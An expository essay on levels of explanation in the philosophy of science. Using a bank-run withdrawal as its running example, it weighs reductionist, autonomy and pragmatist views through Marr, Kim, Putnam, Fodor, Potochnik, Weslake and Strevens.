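# Levels of explanation and whether an explanation's worth depends on its use

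## What a level of explanation is, and how use could matter to it

A level of explanation is a class of answers to a why or how question that describe a system in the same kind of terms. Psychologists answer in terms of beliefs and desires, neuroscientists in terms of neurons, and physicists in terms of particles and fields, and all of them can be right about the same event. Philosophers of science have argued since at least the 1950s about how such answers fit together and whether one of them is the best. Part of the argument is about whether one explanation can be better than another in itself, or only for someone who wants to do something with it.

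### One withdrawal, five explanations

Suppose a rumour about a bank spreads on a Thursday evening. On Friday morning a depositor queues at her branch and withdraws all her savings. Why did she do it?

An economist can answer in social terms. A bank owes its depositors their money on demand but has lent most of it out for years ahead, so it cannot pay everyone at once. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, Diamond and Dybvig (1983) present a model in which ordinary deposit contracts have more than one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only what they themselves do. In one equilibrium, people withdraw only if they need the money, and the bank survives. In another, they rush to withdraw because they expect the bank to fail, and the rush can force it to sell assets at a loss and fail. On this account, the depositor withdrew because the bank's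 customers had moved from the first equilibrium to the second.

A psychologist would describe the woman's state of mind. She had heard the rumour, believed that others would act on it, and was afraid of losing her savings. Researchers can study such states experimentally. Dijk (2017), in *Bank run psychology*, induced fear, sadness or happiness in volunteers before they played a bank-run game, to test whether a depositor's psychological state helps to set off a run.

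A neuroscientist would start with activity in her eyes and ears as she read the messages on her phone and listened to a neighbour, then trace it through the parts of the brain that deal with threat and planning to the motor neurons that drove her legs and her signing hand. Each neuron fired when channels in its membrane opened and let ions through. In physical terms, a body of some sixty kilograms moved from a front door to a counter, and forces and stored chemical energy account for every step. In quantum terms, a vast collection of electrons and nuclei began the morning in one joint state and passed into another according to the Schrödinger equation, the law by which such states change over time. Nobody could write that state down, because her body alone contains about 10^28 atoms.

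The five accounts do not compete. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in their introduction to the collection *Levels of Explanation*, illustrate this with a bushfire. Lightning or a discarded match may have started it, and evidence for one is evidence against the other. Explaining the same fire by the effect of climate change on extreme weather contradicts neither. Similarly, "she was afraid for her savings" and "she had a builder to pay" are rival psychological explanations of what the depositor did, and probably only one is true, but neither conflicts with the account in terms of ions.

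### The terms, on this example

The explanandum is the fact to be explained, which here is that she withdrew her savings. In the model of explanation that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948, the statements that explain it are called the explanans, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*.

"She withdrew her savings" doesn't fully specify what needs explaining, because someone who asks why she did it usually has alternatives in mind, which philosophers call the contrast class. If the question is why she withdrew on Friday rather than Thursday, the answer is that the rumour started on Thursday night. If the question is why she withdrew her savings and her brother, who uses the same branch, did not, the answer may be that her balance exceeds the limit of the deposit insurance and his does not. Both questions are about the same event, but the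 answers cite different causes.

Coarse-graining means grouping many detailed states of a system into fewer states and ignoring the differences within each group. For example, the detailed physical states that the bank and its surroundings could be in at ten o'clock on Friday can be divided into those in which she has her money and those in which she doesn't. This grouping ignores which hand she used and the serial numbers on the notes. List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, bases one formal definition of a level on this idea. It defines a level of description as an equivalence relation on a set of possibilities, which is a rule for which of them count as the same. One level is higher than another if its groups are strictly coarser.

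Higher-level facts supervene on lower-level facts when the higher-level facts cannot differ unless some lower-level fact differs. If the higher level sorts detailed states into groups, and f(s) is the group to which state s belongs, then f(s) ≠ f(t) implies s ≠ t. The reverse does not hold, since many different detailed states share a group.

Higher-level facts can depend on lower-level facts outside the object they describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) describes a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same pattern of colours, so the colours supervene on the canvas, but the price does not, because the copy will sell for far less at auction. Similarly, a counterfeit banknote could match a genuine one atom for atom and still not be money, because being money depends on who printed it and with what authority. The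 fact that the depositor withdrew her *savings* therefore does not supervene on her body, or even on everything inside the branch. The "surroundings" have to include the central bank, the law and some history.

In multiple realisation, one higher-level state can consist of many different lower-level states. For example, she might have left with cash, a cheque or a confirmed transfer. The classic illustration, from Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974), is also about money. Some monetary exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and others involve signing a cheque. Fodor was willing to grant that each of these exchanges also has a true description in physics, but the physical descriptions have nothing interesting in common.

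An intervention changes one variable alone to see what else changes as a result. A government could guarantee all deposits on Thursday night and leave everything else as it was. If no queue forms, the missing guarantee was part of the explanation. Dijk's attempt to change people's emotions before the game is an intervention at the psychological level, and an anaesthetic that blocked the nerves in the depositor's arm would be one at the neural level.

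The word "alone" raises a difficulty, though. If her beliefs supervene on her brain and its surroundings, nobody can change a belief without also changing something in her brain or its surroundings. Michael Baumgartner has raised this kind of objection to causal models that span several levels. As Robertson and Wilson summarise it, Brad Weslake replies that variables belong in the same model only if it is possible, in the widest sense, to manipulate them independently.

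### Other things that people call levels

Robertson and Wilson pair questions with candidate answers and sort the pairs by the relation "is at the same level as". They do not assume that every question has a correct answer at every level, and they leave it to fuller theories to specify what puts two answers at the same level. They insist that explanatory levels differ from five other things that are also called levels.

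A difference in the amount of detail is not enough to make a new level of explanation. Suppose that the depositor's balance is £8,412.37 and a clerk rounds it to £8,400. The rounding is a coarse-graining in the strict sense, and the rounded figure supervenes on the exact one, but it does not bring with it a new class of questions, as a new explanatory level should. Robertson and Wilson point out that any choice of what to leave out, however arbitrary, yields a level that differs only in detail, so nobody learns anything of substance about a system from hearing that a rounder description of it exists.

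The same balances can also be grouped into those above the insurance limit and those below. This grouping discards far more information than the clerk did, but it does raise new questions, such as why the people above the limit arrived first. So whether the groups correspond to something else in the world matters much more than how many digits are thrown away. Eleanor Knox makes a similar demand of levels in physics, which she thinks require a *useful* change of variables.

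Levels could also be defined by scale, which works well in parts of physics. But sizes can always be ordered from small to large, and explanatory levels need not be. In List's example, biology and geology may both be at a higher level than physics without either being higher than the other. Craver (2015) adds in *Levels* that astrophysicists study things many orders of magnitude larger than economists do, and it would be odd to place astrophysics above economics for that reason.

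Levels can also be defined by composition. In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided the world into six layers (elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, organisms and societies), where the things in each layer are parts of the things in the layer above. Few philosophers now defend this scheme. Jaegwon Kim observed that a slab of marble is no "higher" an entity than the smaller pieces of marble in it. Robertson and Wilson object that wholes owe much of their behaviour to interactions among their parts, so a list of parts explains little. A bank run illustrates their objection well, because the same depositors with the same balances make up both the calm equilibrium and the run.

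Some biologists and philosophers therefore speak of levels of organisation, which take account of how the parts fit together. Robertson and Wilson object that much organisation explains little. If the organisation is also required to explain something, the idea becomes a version of their own notion.

Mechanistic levels come closest. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised interactions produce some behaviour of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a neuron firing, with the membrane, ion channels and ions as parts. For Craver, something is at a lower level than a mechanism if it is one of the mechanism's working components. This makes levels local. An ion channel is below the neuron it helps to fire, but there need not be an answer to whether it is level with the lock on the bank's vault. Robertson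 and Wilson decline to define all levels this way only because some explanations, for instance in mathematics, involve no parts and wholes.

Their own framework is neutral on whether levels belong to nature or to the people who investigate it. Angela Potochnik, one of its critics, argues in the same volume that philosophers should give up the whole framework of levels.

### Marr's cash register

In cognitive science and computing, "levels" often means the three levels Marr described in *Vision* (1982). He introduced them using the example of a supermarket cash register.

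The top level covers what the device computes and why it computes that. A cash register adds, rather than multiplies, because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the goods reach the cashier should not affect the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its cost. These are the mathematical rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr held that together they define addition.

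Strictly, these four expectations do not single out addition. The rule "cube both prices, add the cubes and take the cube root" also satisfies all four, but gives a bill of about £4.50 for a £3 item and a £4 item. Adding the expectation that a one-penny item always raises the bill by one penny singles out addition for whole numbers of pence. The corrected argument is still of the same kind, because it explains what the machine does by the job it has to do, without mentioning its insides.

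The middle level is the procedure and the way of writing numbers it uses. A cash register might use Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when the sum passes nine, or it might use binary, in which thirty-seven is 100101. The bottom level is the material that carries out the procedure. A child with a pencil can follow the same carrying procedure as the wires and transistors in a cash register. One of Marr's examples is a noughts-and-crosses machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to run a standard program.

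These levels constrain one another only loosely, so a given fact may need explaining at one particular level. The afterimage you see after looking at a light bulb has mainly to do with the physical machinery of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Marr allowed that some network of neurons must have two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation of the flipping that left out the drawing's two equally good three-dimensional readings.

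The number of levels need not be three. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had counted four, with a separate level for committing a procedure to particular mechanisms. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, suggested that Marr had identified three kinds of question, which an investigator can ask at each of many levels of organisation. In a computer, one program may run on top of another, which runs on top of a third, and an investigator can ask of each what it computes, how, and what carries out its basic steps. On this reading, we have to study brains to find out how many such layers they have. McClamrock's reading seems the better one, and it agrees with Craver's insistence on keeping Marr's levels apart from levels of mechanism. Levels of mechanism relate parts to wholes, as a transistor is part of a cash register, whereas the register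 is not part of the addition it performs.

### How use could matter

People want explanations for different reasons. A finance minister may want to prevent the next run, a doctor to treat the depositor's anxiety, a historian simply to know what happened. Such purposes could bear on explanation in three ways, here called the three dependence claims:

- Use selects the question.
- Use ranks the true answers to one fixed question.
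- Use decides whether something explains at all.

Hardly anyone denies that the intended use of an explanation determines which question it should answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* observes that even the most traditional theory can accept this, since interests then determine only which fact someone wants to understand. The accompanying *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describe how stating the contrast class can remove some apparent dependence on context. For example, the right answer to why the depositor withdrew her money seems to vary with the audience. But if the question is why she withdrew it on Friday rather than Thursday, whether the rumour accounts for the difference looks like a plain matter of fact.

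The claim that use decides whether something explains at all is much more radical. It implies that even when a question is fully specified, the same true answer could explain a fact for one person but not for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry identifies this claim as the real threat to traditional theories, and attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen.

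The dispute about levels, however, is mainly over whether the ranking of true answers to one fixed question depends on their use. All five accounts of the withdrawal can be true, and most parties grant that each explains something, but they disagree about which are better. Reductionists about explanation hold that the more detailed, lower-level account is always at least as good, convenience aside. Defenders of the autonomy view hold that some higher-level explanations are better than lower-level ones, whatever anyone wants them for. Pragmatists hold that how good an explanation is depends on the question, interests and purposes of the people who use it.

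Suppose the minister and the doctor both ask why she withdrew her money rather than leaving it in the bank. The minister, who can guarantee deposits, gets more from the economist's account, and the doctor gets more from the psychologist's. A pragmatist will say that they are asking the same question and that its answers rank differently for each of them. An opponent will reply that they are using the same words to ask different questions, because the minister is comparing Friday with a day without a queue, and the doctor is comparing the patient with a calmer one. If that reply always works, the claim that use affects the ranking amounts only to the uncontroversial point that use determines which question is being asked. To resist it, a pragmatist needs a case in which the contrast class is fully explicit and the ranking of two true answers still changes with the purpose.

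"Use" also has an uncontroversial sense. Hempel's theory ties explanation to prediction, and James Woodward's ties it to manipulation and control. Prediction and control are useful, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that goals so widely shared do not make explanation depend on the psychology of a particular audience. The dispute is about cases in which people's purposes differ.

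The experiments that might decide such a case mostly can't be done on a depositor, because nobody can read the state of every neuron, set her fear to a chosen value and run Friday morning again. Researchers can do the equivalent with a trained neural network, which is a program that turns an input, such as a text in numerical form, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good, and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they vary with the input. In a simple network, each unit computes its activation as a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x's are activations from earlier units, the w's are weights, b is another number that training sets, and f is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. All these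 numbers are stored in ordinary computer memory, so anyone who has the weights and a machine to run them on can read every number, overwrite any one of them while leaving the input and the other weights alone, and repeat the run as often as they like.

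## The view that the most detailed explanation is the best

A reductionist about explanation thinks that someone who could follow every ion in the depositor's body would have an explanation of her withdrawal at least as good as any coarser one. This is now a minority view. According to Robertson and Wilson, philosophers of explanation have gradually come to accept as orthodox that the best explanations need not be at the fundamental level. But the arguments for reductionism are good, and anyone who rejects it has to explain where they go wrong.

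### Fragments of an ideal text

If someone asks why a Geiger counter is clicking, "because that rock contains uranium" is a decent answer, although it mentions no law and leaves out how uranium decays and how the counter works. In *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, Railton (1981) accounts for how so short an answer can explain anything by imagining an "ideal explanatory text" behind it. For an ordinary causal process, this text contains every link in the network of causes that led to the event, a full description of the mechanisms, and a derivation from theory of every law involved. It covers all levels of analysis, and if time is continuous it is infinitely long. Railton thinks scientists aim to be able, in principle, to produce any part of the text, though nobody has to write it.

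An actual explanation gives information about this text by reducing a reader's uncertainty about what it contains. Explanations therefore lie on a continuum, from less informative to more. "The muon decayed because it was unstable" is near the bottom, and the remark about uranium is a little higher. Railton's account of a weed that survived spraying is higher still: the herbicide cut its chance of lasting 24 hours from 0.9999 to 0.05, and by luck it lasted. The accounts in physics textbooks come near the top.

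Lewis (1986), in *Causal Explanation*, holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, but also the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Other things being equal, more correct information is better, though no explanation can reach the point where nothing true and relevant remains to add. Lewis grants that hearers may want only one part of the history, or may get more than they can take in. He thinks the same is true when people are told about anything large and complicated, such as Melbourne's trams, and he denies that explanation has a pragmatics of its own. So a hearer's purposes can make one act of explaining more helpful than another, but they do not alter how much explanatory information each contains.

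This is not yet reductionism, because Railton's ideal text covers every level and information about neurons has no automatic priority over information about fear. Cohnitz, in *Explanations are like salted peanuts*, adds two claims that rank explanations. The first is that if one mechanism reduces to a more fundamental one, an explanation that cites the fundamental one contains more information about the ideal text. The second is that an explanation with more of this information has more explanatory value. Cohnitz concedes that the first claim is a matter of definition, so the argument depends on the second.

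Simple logic supports the ranking. If one statement implies another, it rules out at least as many possibilities. Given supervenience, a complete physical description of the bank and its surroundings implies that the depositor withdrew her savings, but her withdrawal doesn't imply that description. But Railton had no general measure of how much information a statement carries, and his definition lets in silly cases. On his account, telling someone that the ideal text for a radioactive decay is more than a hundred words long counts as an explanation of the decay, though a very poor one. A reductionist needs a better reason to think that more information means a better explanation.

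### Opening the black boxes

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, think that an explanation shows what the explanandum depends on, and that it is deeper if it answers a wider range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Such an explanation gives the actual values of some variables X₁, …, Xₙ and a generalisation Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ) that would still hold under at least some interventions that change Y. For example, a plant's height might follow the rule Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U, where X₁ is the water it gets, X₂ is the fertiliser and U stands for unknown sources of error. A gardener can use this rule to estimate how tall the plant would have grown with more water, but the rule fails if the gardener adds all the extra water on the last day of the season. A theory of the plant's physiology should still hold in that case, so it gives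 a deeper explanation.

Their comparison of Galileo's law with Newton's laws illustrates the same point with numbers. Galileo's law for falling bodies is h = 4.9t², where h is the height in metres and t is the time in seconds. Newton's laws imply that, near the surface of a planet of mass M and radius R, h = (GM/2R²)t², where G is the gravitational constant. Substituting the Earth's mass and radius gives Galileo's law, and substituting those of Mars gives about h = 1.9t². A fall of 4.9 metres therefore takes one second on Earth and about 1.6 seconds on Mars. Someone who knows only Galileo's law can work out how long a fall from a greater height would take, but not how long a fall on another planet would take.

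Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, shows how Hitchcock and Woodward's criterion implies that lower-level explanations are always better, though they do not draw that conclusion themselves. The explanation that a car speeds up because the driver presses the pedal treats the engine as a black box. An account of the engine's parts and their connections answers every question about the pedal that the first explanation answers. It also answers questions about what would happen if something, such as a blocked fuel line, stopped the pedal from controlling the speed. The same reasoning applies to each part of the engine, and to the parts of those parts, so each more detailed explanation answers all the what-if questions that the coarser one answers, and more.

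Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, argues that anyone who measures an explanation's depth only by the what-if questions it answers must rank fundamental physics first. If everything supervenes on the physical, every question about what would have happened in some physically possible situation corresponds to a question about physical variables, and a complete physics answers all of those. Weslake dislikes this conclusion and proposes a further kind of depth to avoid it.

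The question "What if she had not been afraid?", however, does not pick out one physical state. Countless arrangements of her neurons would count as calm, and in a few of them she might have joined the queue anyway. Physical laws fix an outcome, or a probability, for each arrangement, but someone still has to say which arrangements count as calm and how much weight each deserves. Weslake replies to worries of this kind that the physical account fails to answer the question without a translation into higher-level terms, but that with one it is as deep as the higher-level account. That seems right, but it means that the account that is better than psychology is physics plus a translation of psychological terms.

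The reductionist also has to compare finished explanations rather than those published so far. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that depth can conflict with accuracy. A rule of thumb fitted to one kind of plant may predict its height better than a deep theory of growth, and they think this is common in biology and the social sciences.

### What is left for a belief to do

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument threatens higher-level explanations more directly. It suggests that, once the physical causes are in place, the depositor's beliefs and fears have nothing left to do. Applied to her signature on the withdrawal slip, the premises are:

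1. Her fear is not identical to any physical state.
2. Her fear supervenes on the physical state of her brain and its surroundings.
3. The movement of her hand has a sufficient physical cause, because tracing the causes of a physical event never requires leaving the physical domain.
4. No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two bullets reach a victim's heart together.
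5. Her signature is not a case of overdetermination.

By the first premise, the fear would be a second cause of the movement, but the physical cause already suffices, so there is no room for another. The same problem arises if the fear acts only on another mental state, her decision to sign. By the second premise, the decision has a physical basis too, and the fear could bring about the decision only by bringing about that basis, which already has a sufficient physical cause.

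The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes the argument as the main one against physicalists who deny that mental states are identical to physical ones. Kim gave up the first premise rather than conclude that fear has no effects. Mendola's *Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument* (2022) summarises the result as the claim that, if physicalism is true, mental properties have effects only when they are identical to physical properties.

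Kim's *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa* (1990) defends a parallel principle about explanation, that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. McIntyre reads Kim as claiming that, where supervenience holds, the only genuine explanation is a reductive one. But the principle itself allows both a psychological and a neural explanation of the same event if the truth of the psychological one depends on neural facts, because the two are then not independent. How much the principle rules out depends on what "complete" and "independent" mean, and *Kim on Causal Exclusion* points out that Kim declined to define them.

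Interventionists reject the fourth premise, at least as a test of what counts as a cause. In Franklin-Hall's summary of their theory, X causes Y if, in some background circumstances, a possible intervention on X would change Y. If someone had calmed the depositor on Thursday night, she would have stayed home on Friday. So her fear was a cause of the withdrawal, even though the state of her neurons was sufficient for it.

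Baumgartner objects that the theory's own definition of an intervention rules this out. An intervention on her fear must not affect the withdrawal by any route that bypasses the fear. But any change in the fear brings a change in the neural state on which it supervenes, and that state affects the withdrawal directly, through the nerves to her hand. Holding the neural state fixed doesn't help, because then the fear cannot change either. So no intervention on the fear with respect to the withdrawal is possible, and by the interventionist's own test the fear causes nothing.

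Weslake replies that F and N do not belong in the same causal model, because nobody could set them independently. The model that contains F may also contain her bank balance and her neighbour's gossip. An intervention on F must not change those, but it may change N.

People follow this rule in ordinary cases, which suggests it wasn't invented just to save the theory. Franklin-Hall discusses a car that crashes on a bend at 50 mph when any speed above 30 mph would have caused a crash. To find out whether exceeding 30 mph caused the crash, nobody would try to slow the car below 30 while keeping it at 50. So the reply seems to succeed for those who accept that causes are things that make a difference under intervention. A defender of Kim can still insist that a real cause has to produce its effect, and that it isn't enough for the effect to depend on it.

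Even if the exclusion argument works, it gives only limited support to reductionism about explanation. Suppose Kim is right and the fear is just a neural state. Then "she was afraid" and a description of her neurons refer to the same cause, but this leaves open which description better explains the withdrawal.

### When the full account is too long to write

A more practical objection is that nobody could ever have the detailed account. Quantum mechanics describes a particle with two possible states, such as an electron whose spin is up or down, by two complex numbers called amplitudes, whose squared sizes give the probabilities of finding it in each state. Two such particles have four joint states (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down) and need four amplitudes, and each further particle doubles the number, so 300 particles need 2^300. Since 2^10 is about a thousand, 2^300 is about 10^90.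 The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so recording all the amplitudes would require each atom to store ten billion of them. The depositor's body contains 10^28 atoms, so describing it would take far more amplitudes still.

If the 300 particles are entirely uncorrelated, only 600 amplitudes are needed to describe their state. But particles that interact generally become correlated, so a reductionist cannot assume the description will be this simple.

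The reductionist answers that this is our limitation, not a flaw in the explanation. Railton allows the ideal text to be infinite. Lewis separates the act of explaining from the information it conveys, and accepts that some explanatory information might have no finite expression in any language we could use. If 10^90 numbers are too many for us, the act of explaining will fail, but the explanatory facts remain.

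To test this answer, we can imagine the limit gone and see whether the coarser explanation keeps any advantage. If a clerk rounds a balance to save time, rounding has no advantage once the clerk has unlimited time. Robert Batterman thinks other cases are different. In a passage that Jansson quotes in *The Explanatory Value of Selecting the Appropriate Scale(s)*, he argues that the details of each system do not explain why systems with different details behave alike, and that even a completed physics would not change this.

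Batterman's example, as Cohnitz presents it, is the "chaos game". A player marks the three corners of a triangle, starts at one and rolls a three-sided die. The player puts a dot halfway between the current position and the corner the die selects, then rolls again from the new dot. After many rolls the dots form a Sierpinski triangle, a pattern of triangles with triangular holes at every scale. A complete physical history of the rolls explains why each dot is where it is, but he asks why almost every other sequence of rolls would have produced the same pattern.

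Cohnitz replies that the history of one game explains one picture, while a regularity across games is a different explanandum and needs its own ideal text. Railton adds that the stability of an outcome is information about the causal process. For example, it would be informative to learn that a world war would have come without the bomb in Sarajevo. A being without our limits could also work through all the other sequences and see that nearly all of them produce the triangle.

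The reductionist is still right that the full account lacks no information, but it does not follow that all of that information improves the answer. Someone who wants to know why nearly every game ends in the same pattern gains nothing from a record of how the die tumbled on the ninth roll, even if they could read it easily. The advantage of leaving that record out therefore does not depend on our cognitive limits.

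### More detail or more relevant detail

In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue that adding detail does not always improve an explanation that cites mechanisms, but that adding relevant detail does, other things being equal. Which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained. A complete explanation of why one thing happened rather than another would include all and only the factors that make a difference between the two.

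Hitchcock and Woodward's criterion already excludes some irrelevant additions. Joining Galileo's law to a law about gases lets us answer more questions overall, but no more questions about falling bodies, so it doesn't deepen the explanation of a fall. Imbert (2013) doubts that this is enough. He argues that making an explanation deeper in Woodward's sense can require including irrelevant facts, and that the result may explain less well while still giving people some control over the system. If he is right, a reductionist cannot show that a more detailed explanation is better just by counting the what-if questions it answers.

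The claim is more plausible and much less reductionist if it is restricted to relevant detail. The position of almost any single ion in the depositor's body adds nothing to an explanation of why she withdrew her savings rather than leaving them in the bank, because she would still have signed the slip if that ion had been somewhere else. Lower-level details still matter when a change in them would have changed what she did, as a blocked nerve in her arm would have.

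## The view that some higher-level explanations are better whoever asks

If the position of a single ion adds nothing to an explanation of the withdrawal, the explanation loses nothing by leaving it out. Defenders of the autonomy view make the stronger claim that leaving out such details can improve an explanation, even for a being who could easily follow every ion.

### Putnam's peg

Hilary Putnam published the best-known example in 1975. In Potochnik's (2010) retelling in *Levels of Explanation Reconceived*, a board has two holes, each an inch across, one round and one square. A cubic peg with sides slightly under an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. The obvious explanation is geometric. The square hole is a little wider than the peg, but the peg's face measures about 1.4 inches from corner to corner, which is too wide for the round hole. Someone could also specify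 every atom in the peg and the board, compute all the paths those atoms could take, and deduce that the peg never gets through the round hole.

Putnam preferred the geometric explanation. Potochnik finds that the reason given in much of the literature is its generality. The geometric explanation applies to pegs and boards of oak, steel or plastic, while the atomic one applies only to things with exactly this arrangement of atoms. A reader told only the dimensions can also infer that the material doesn't matter.

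On Weslake's reading, Putnam thought that for some facts this kind of generality outweighs every other merit in every context. Weslake sees no reason to believe that, and the peg example gives some reason to doubt it. A peg made of soft butter would go through the round hole if pushed. The geometric explanation works only because the peg and the board are rigid, and explaining that rigidity requires knowing how their atoms hold together. This is easy to miss because the question is why the peg goes through one hole rather than the other, and the peg is equally rigid at both. Someone who asked why this peg stayed out of the round hole when a butter one went in would need to know about the material.

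### Fodor's argument from multiple realisation

Fodor (1974) argued against a more ambitious claim, that every special science (every science other than basic physics) reduces to physics. Suppose a law of economics has the form S₁ → S₂, meaning that situations of one economic kind bring about situations of another. Under Gresham's law, for example, if coins with the same face value contain different amounts of silver, people spend the coins with less silver and hoard those with more, which then disappear from circulation. To reduce such a law in the sense Fodor attacked, a physicist has to find physical kinds P₁ and P₂ that always accompany S₁ and S₂, and a physical law P₁ → P₂ that connects them.

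Fodor thought nobody would find a single physical kind that matches all payments. Payments have nothing interesting in common physically, so the only physical description that covers them all is a long list joined by "or" (this arrangement of shells, or that arrangement of paper and ink, and so on). He denied that the items on such a list form a kind that appears in the laws of physics. If he is right, economists have a law that physicists lack, although every shell and banknote obeys physics.

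The claim that the economists' explanations are better goes a step further. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, criticises the argument and distinguishes two claims a reductionist may make. One is that physics can explain every single occurrence that the special sciences can explain, and the other is that it can explain every higher-level law. Multiple realisation doesn't seem to be an obstacle to the first claim. When someone pays in wampum, certain shells change hands, and the fact that other people pay by cheque makes no difference to the shells' physical history. As for laws, someone with a complete physics could in principle explain, for each kind of money, why the good pieces disappear. Reductionists and their opponents disagree about whether this enormous collection of explanations would be worse than the economist's single one, and Fodor's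 point about kinds doesn't settle the question.

Sober grants that higher-level explanations are more general, but according to Potochnik, he thinks people should sometimes prefer a general explanation and sometimes a specific one. If so, Putnam's geometrical explanation has the merit of being general, and the atomic one has the merit of being specific.

### Is the higher level more general?

Potochnik doubts that higher-level explanations are usually more general than lower-level ones. A lower-level description is a narrower version of a higher-level one only if it includes everything on which the higher-level facts supervene, which is usually a lot. Buying chocolate from a vending machine, like the depositor's withdrawal of her savings, depends on much more than what changes hands. Similar notes must be in circulation, the machine must be working normally, and it must operate on behalf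 of a firm, and no physicist would include all of that in an explanation.

The lower-level explanations that scientists actually give are about much less. To explain why a fox ate a rabbit, one person may cite the large number of foxes in the area, and another may say that the rabbit came within reach of a particular fox. The number of foxes doesn't supervene on the position of one rabbit. Potochnik's main example is evolution. Ecologists can use a single model to explain when organisms of many species begin to reproduce, although the genes involved differ. Geneticists can use a single model to explain how an advantageous trait influenced by two genes spreads, whatever in the environment makes it advantageous. Each model covers cases that the other doesn't, so neither is simply more general. Likewise, in the depositor example, a psychological account of panic also covers crowds fleeing a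 fire, while the economist's model also covers calm depositors who withdraw because they have worked out that everyone else will.

More generality isn't always an improvement, either. Potochnik imagines explaining why a room got dark by saying that someone switched off the light, or the bulb burned out, or night was falling, or someone drew the curtains, or a storm was coming. This explanation applies to nearly every room that gets dark, so it gives almost no information about why this one did. She concludes that an explanation should achieve generality by leaving out what is unimportant. But she thinks what is important depends on the research the explanation is for, a view that is a form of pragmatism.

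Weslake accepts Potochnik's point about the explanations scientists actually give, but his own claim is about ideally complete ones. He calls a whole explanation more abstract if it applies to a wider range of possible situations, and counts abstraction as a kind of depth. For example, when a mole of gas (about 6 × 10^23 molecules) expands at a constant temperature, a complete microscopic explanation of its new pressure gives the position and momentum of every molecule and follows all the collisions. A macroscopic explanation uses the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, to get the pressure P from the volume V, the amount of gas n, the temperature T and a constant R. Every gas that fits the microscopic description also fits the macroscopic one, but not the other way round, so the macroscopic explanation is more abstract.

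A reductionist can match this generality by listing all the microscopic states compatible with the gas's temperature and volume, joined by "or". The list covers the same gases as the law. Weslake replies that it leaves out a world where molecules obey Newtonian rather than quantum mechanics, and that the gas law would hold there too. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, doubts that what happens in physically impossible worlds affects how well the law explains gases in this one. He imagines a world where little men push the molecules around so that they conform to the law. That possibility doesn't seem to make the law any more explanatory. If Woodward is right, the gas law and the list are equally good explanations, and Weslake himself accepts this result wherever the impossible worlds give the higher level no advantage.

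Even without this difficulty, Weslake's version of autonomy is modest. He claims only that higher-level explanations can be deeper in at least one respect and that this respect matters in some contexts, and a pragmatist could agree with that.

### Strevens's procedure

Anyone who values generality needs to know when to stop generalizing. Strevens's kairetic account, set out in *Depth* (2008), is a procedure with a rule for when to stop. Suppose that Suzy throws a rock at a window at 3.8 metres per second and the window breaks, as it would have at any speed above 3 metres per second. Blanchard (2020) uses these numbers for a similar purpose in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*.

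The starting point is a causal model, a set of true statements that together entail that the window broke. According to the review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the derivation must also mirror part of the process that produced the event, so deducing the break from the sound of glass hitting the floor doesn't qualify. The model can be as detailed as physics allows, and may include the moon's slight pull on the rock.

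Next we remove whatever the entailment does not need. We can remove the statement about the moon's pull because the remaining statements still entail that the window broke, which means the pull made no difference to whether it did. But we have to keep some statement about the rock's speed, because the others do not entail that the window broke without it.

We can then make the remaining details less precise. We can replace the exact speed of 3.8 metres per second with "more than 3 metres per second", because the entailment still holds. Suzy's exact speed affected the pattern of the cracks but not whether any formed.

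Blurring could continue indefinitely. "Suzy threw a rock at more than 3 metres per second, or a bomb went off beside the window" is also true, entails that the window broke, and is more general. Strevens prevents this by requiring cohesion, which means roughly that the cases a model covers must bring about the effect in similar ways. On his account, the best model is the abstraction of the original that best combines generality, cohesion and accuracy.

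Strevens uses the same idea to explain why scientists put falsehoods into their models. Collisions between molecules make no difference to whether a gas conforms to Boyle's law, which relates pressure and volume at a fixed temperature. A model can therefore leave out collisions without distorting anything that matters to the explanation. More controversially, he says that some economic models can leave out human irrationality for the same reason.

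Suppose that Billy's rock shatters a bottle that Suzy's rock, close behind, would otherwise have shattered. Strevens's procedure seems to give the right answer, that Suzy's throw does not explain the shattering, but it relies on judgements that entailment does not supply. Suzy's rock has a tiny physical influence on how the bottle shatters, so a fully detailed model includes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* raise the worry that we could then drop Billy's throw from the model, keep Suzy's, and still derive the shattering. To rule out Suzy's throw, Strevens needs a further assumption about how causally alike the two throws are.

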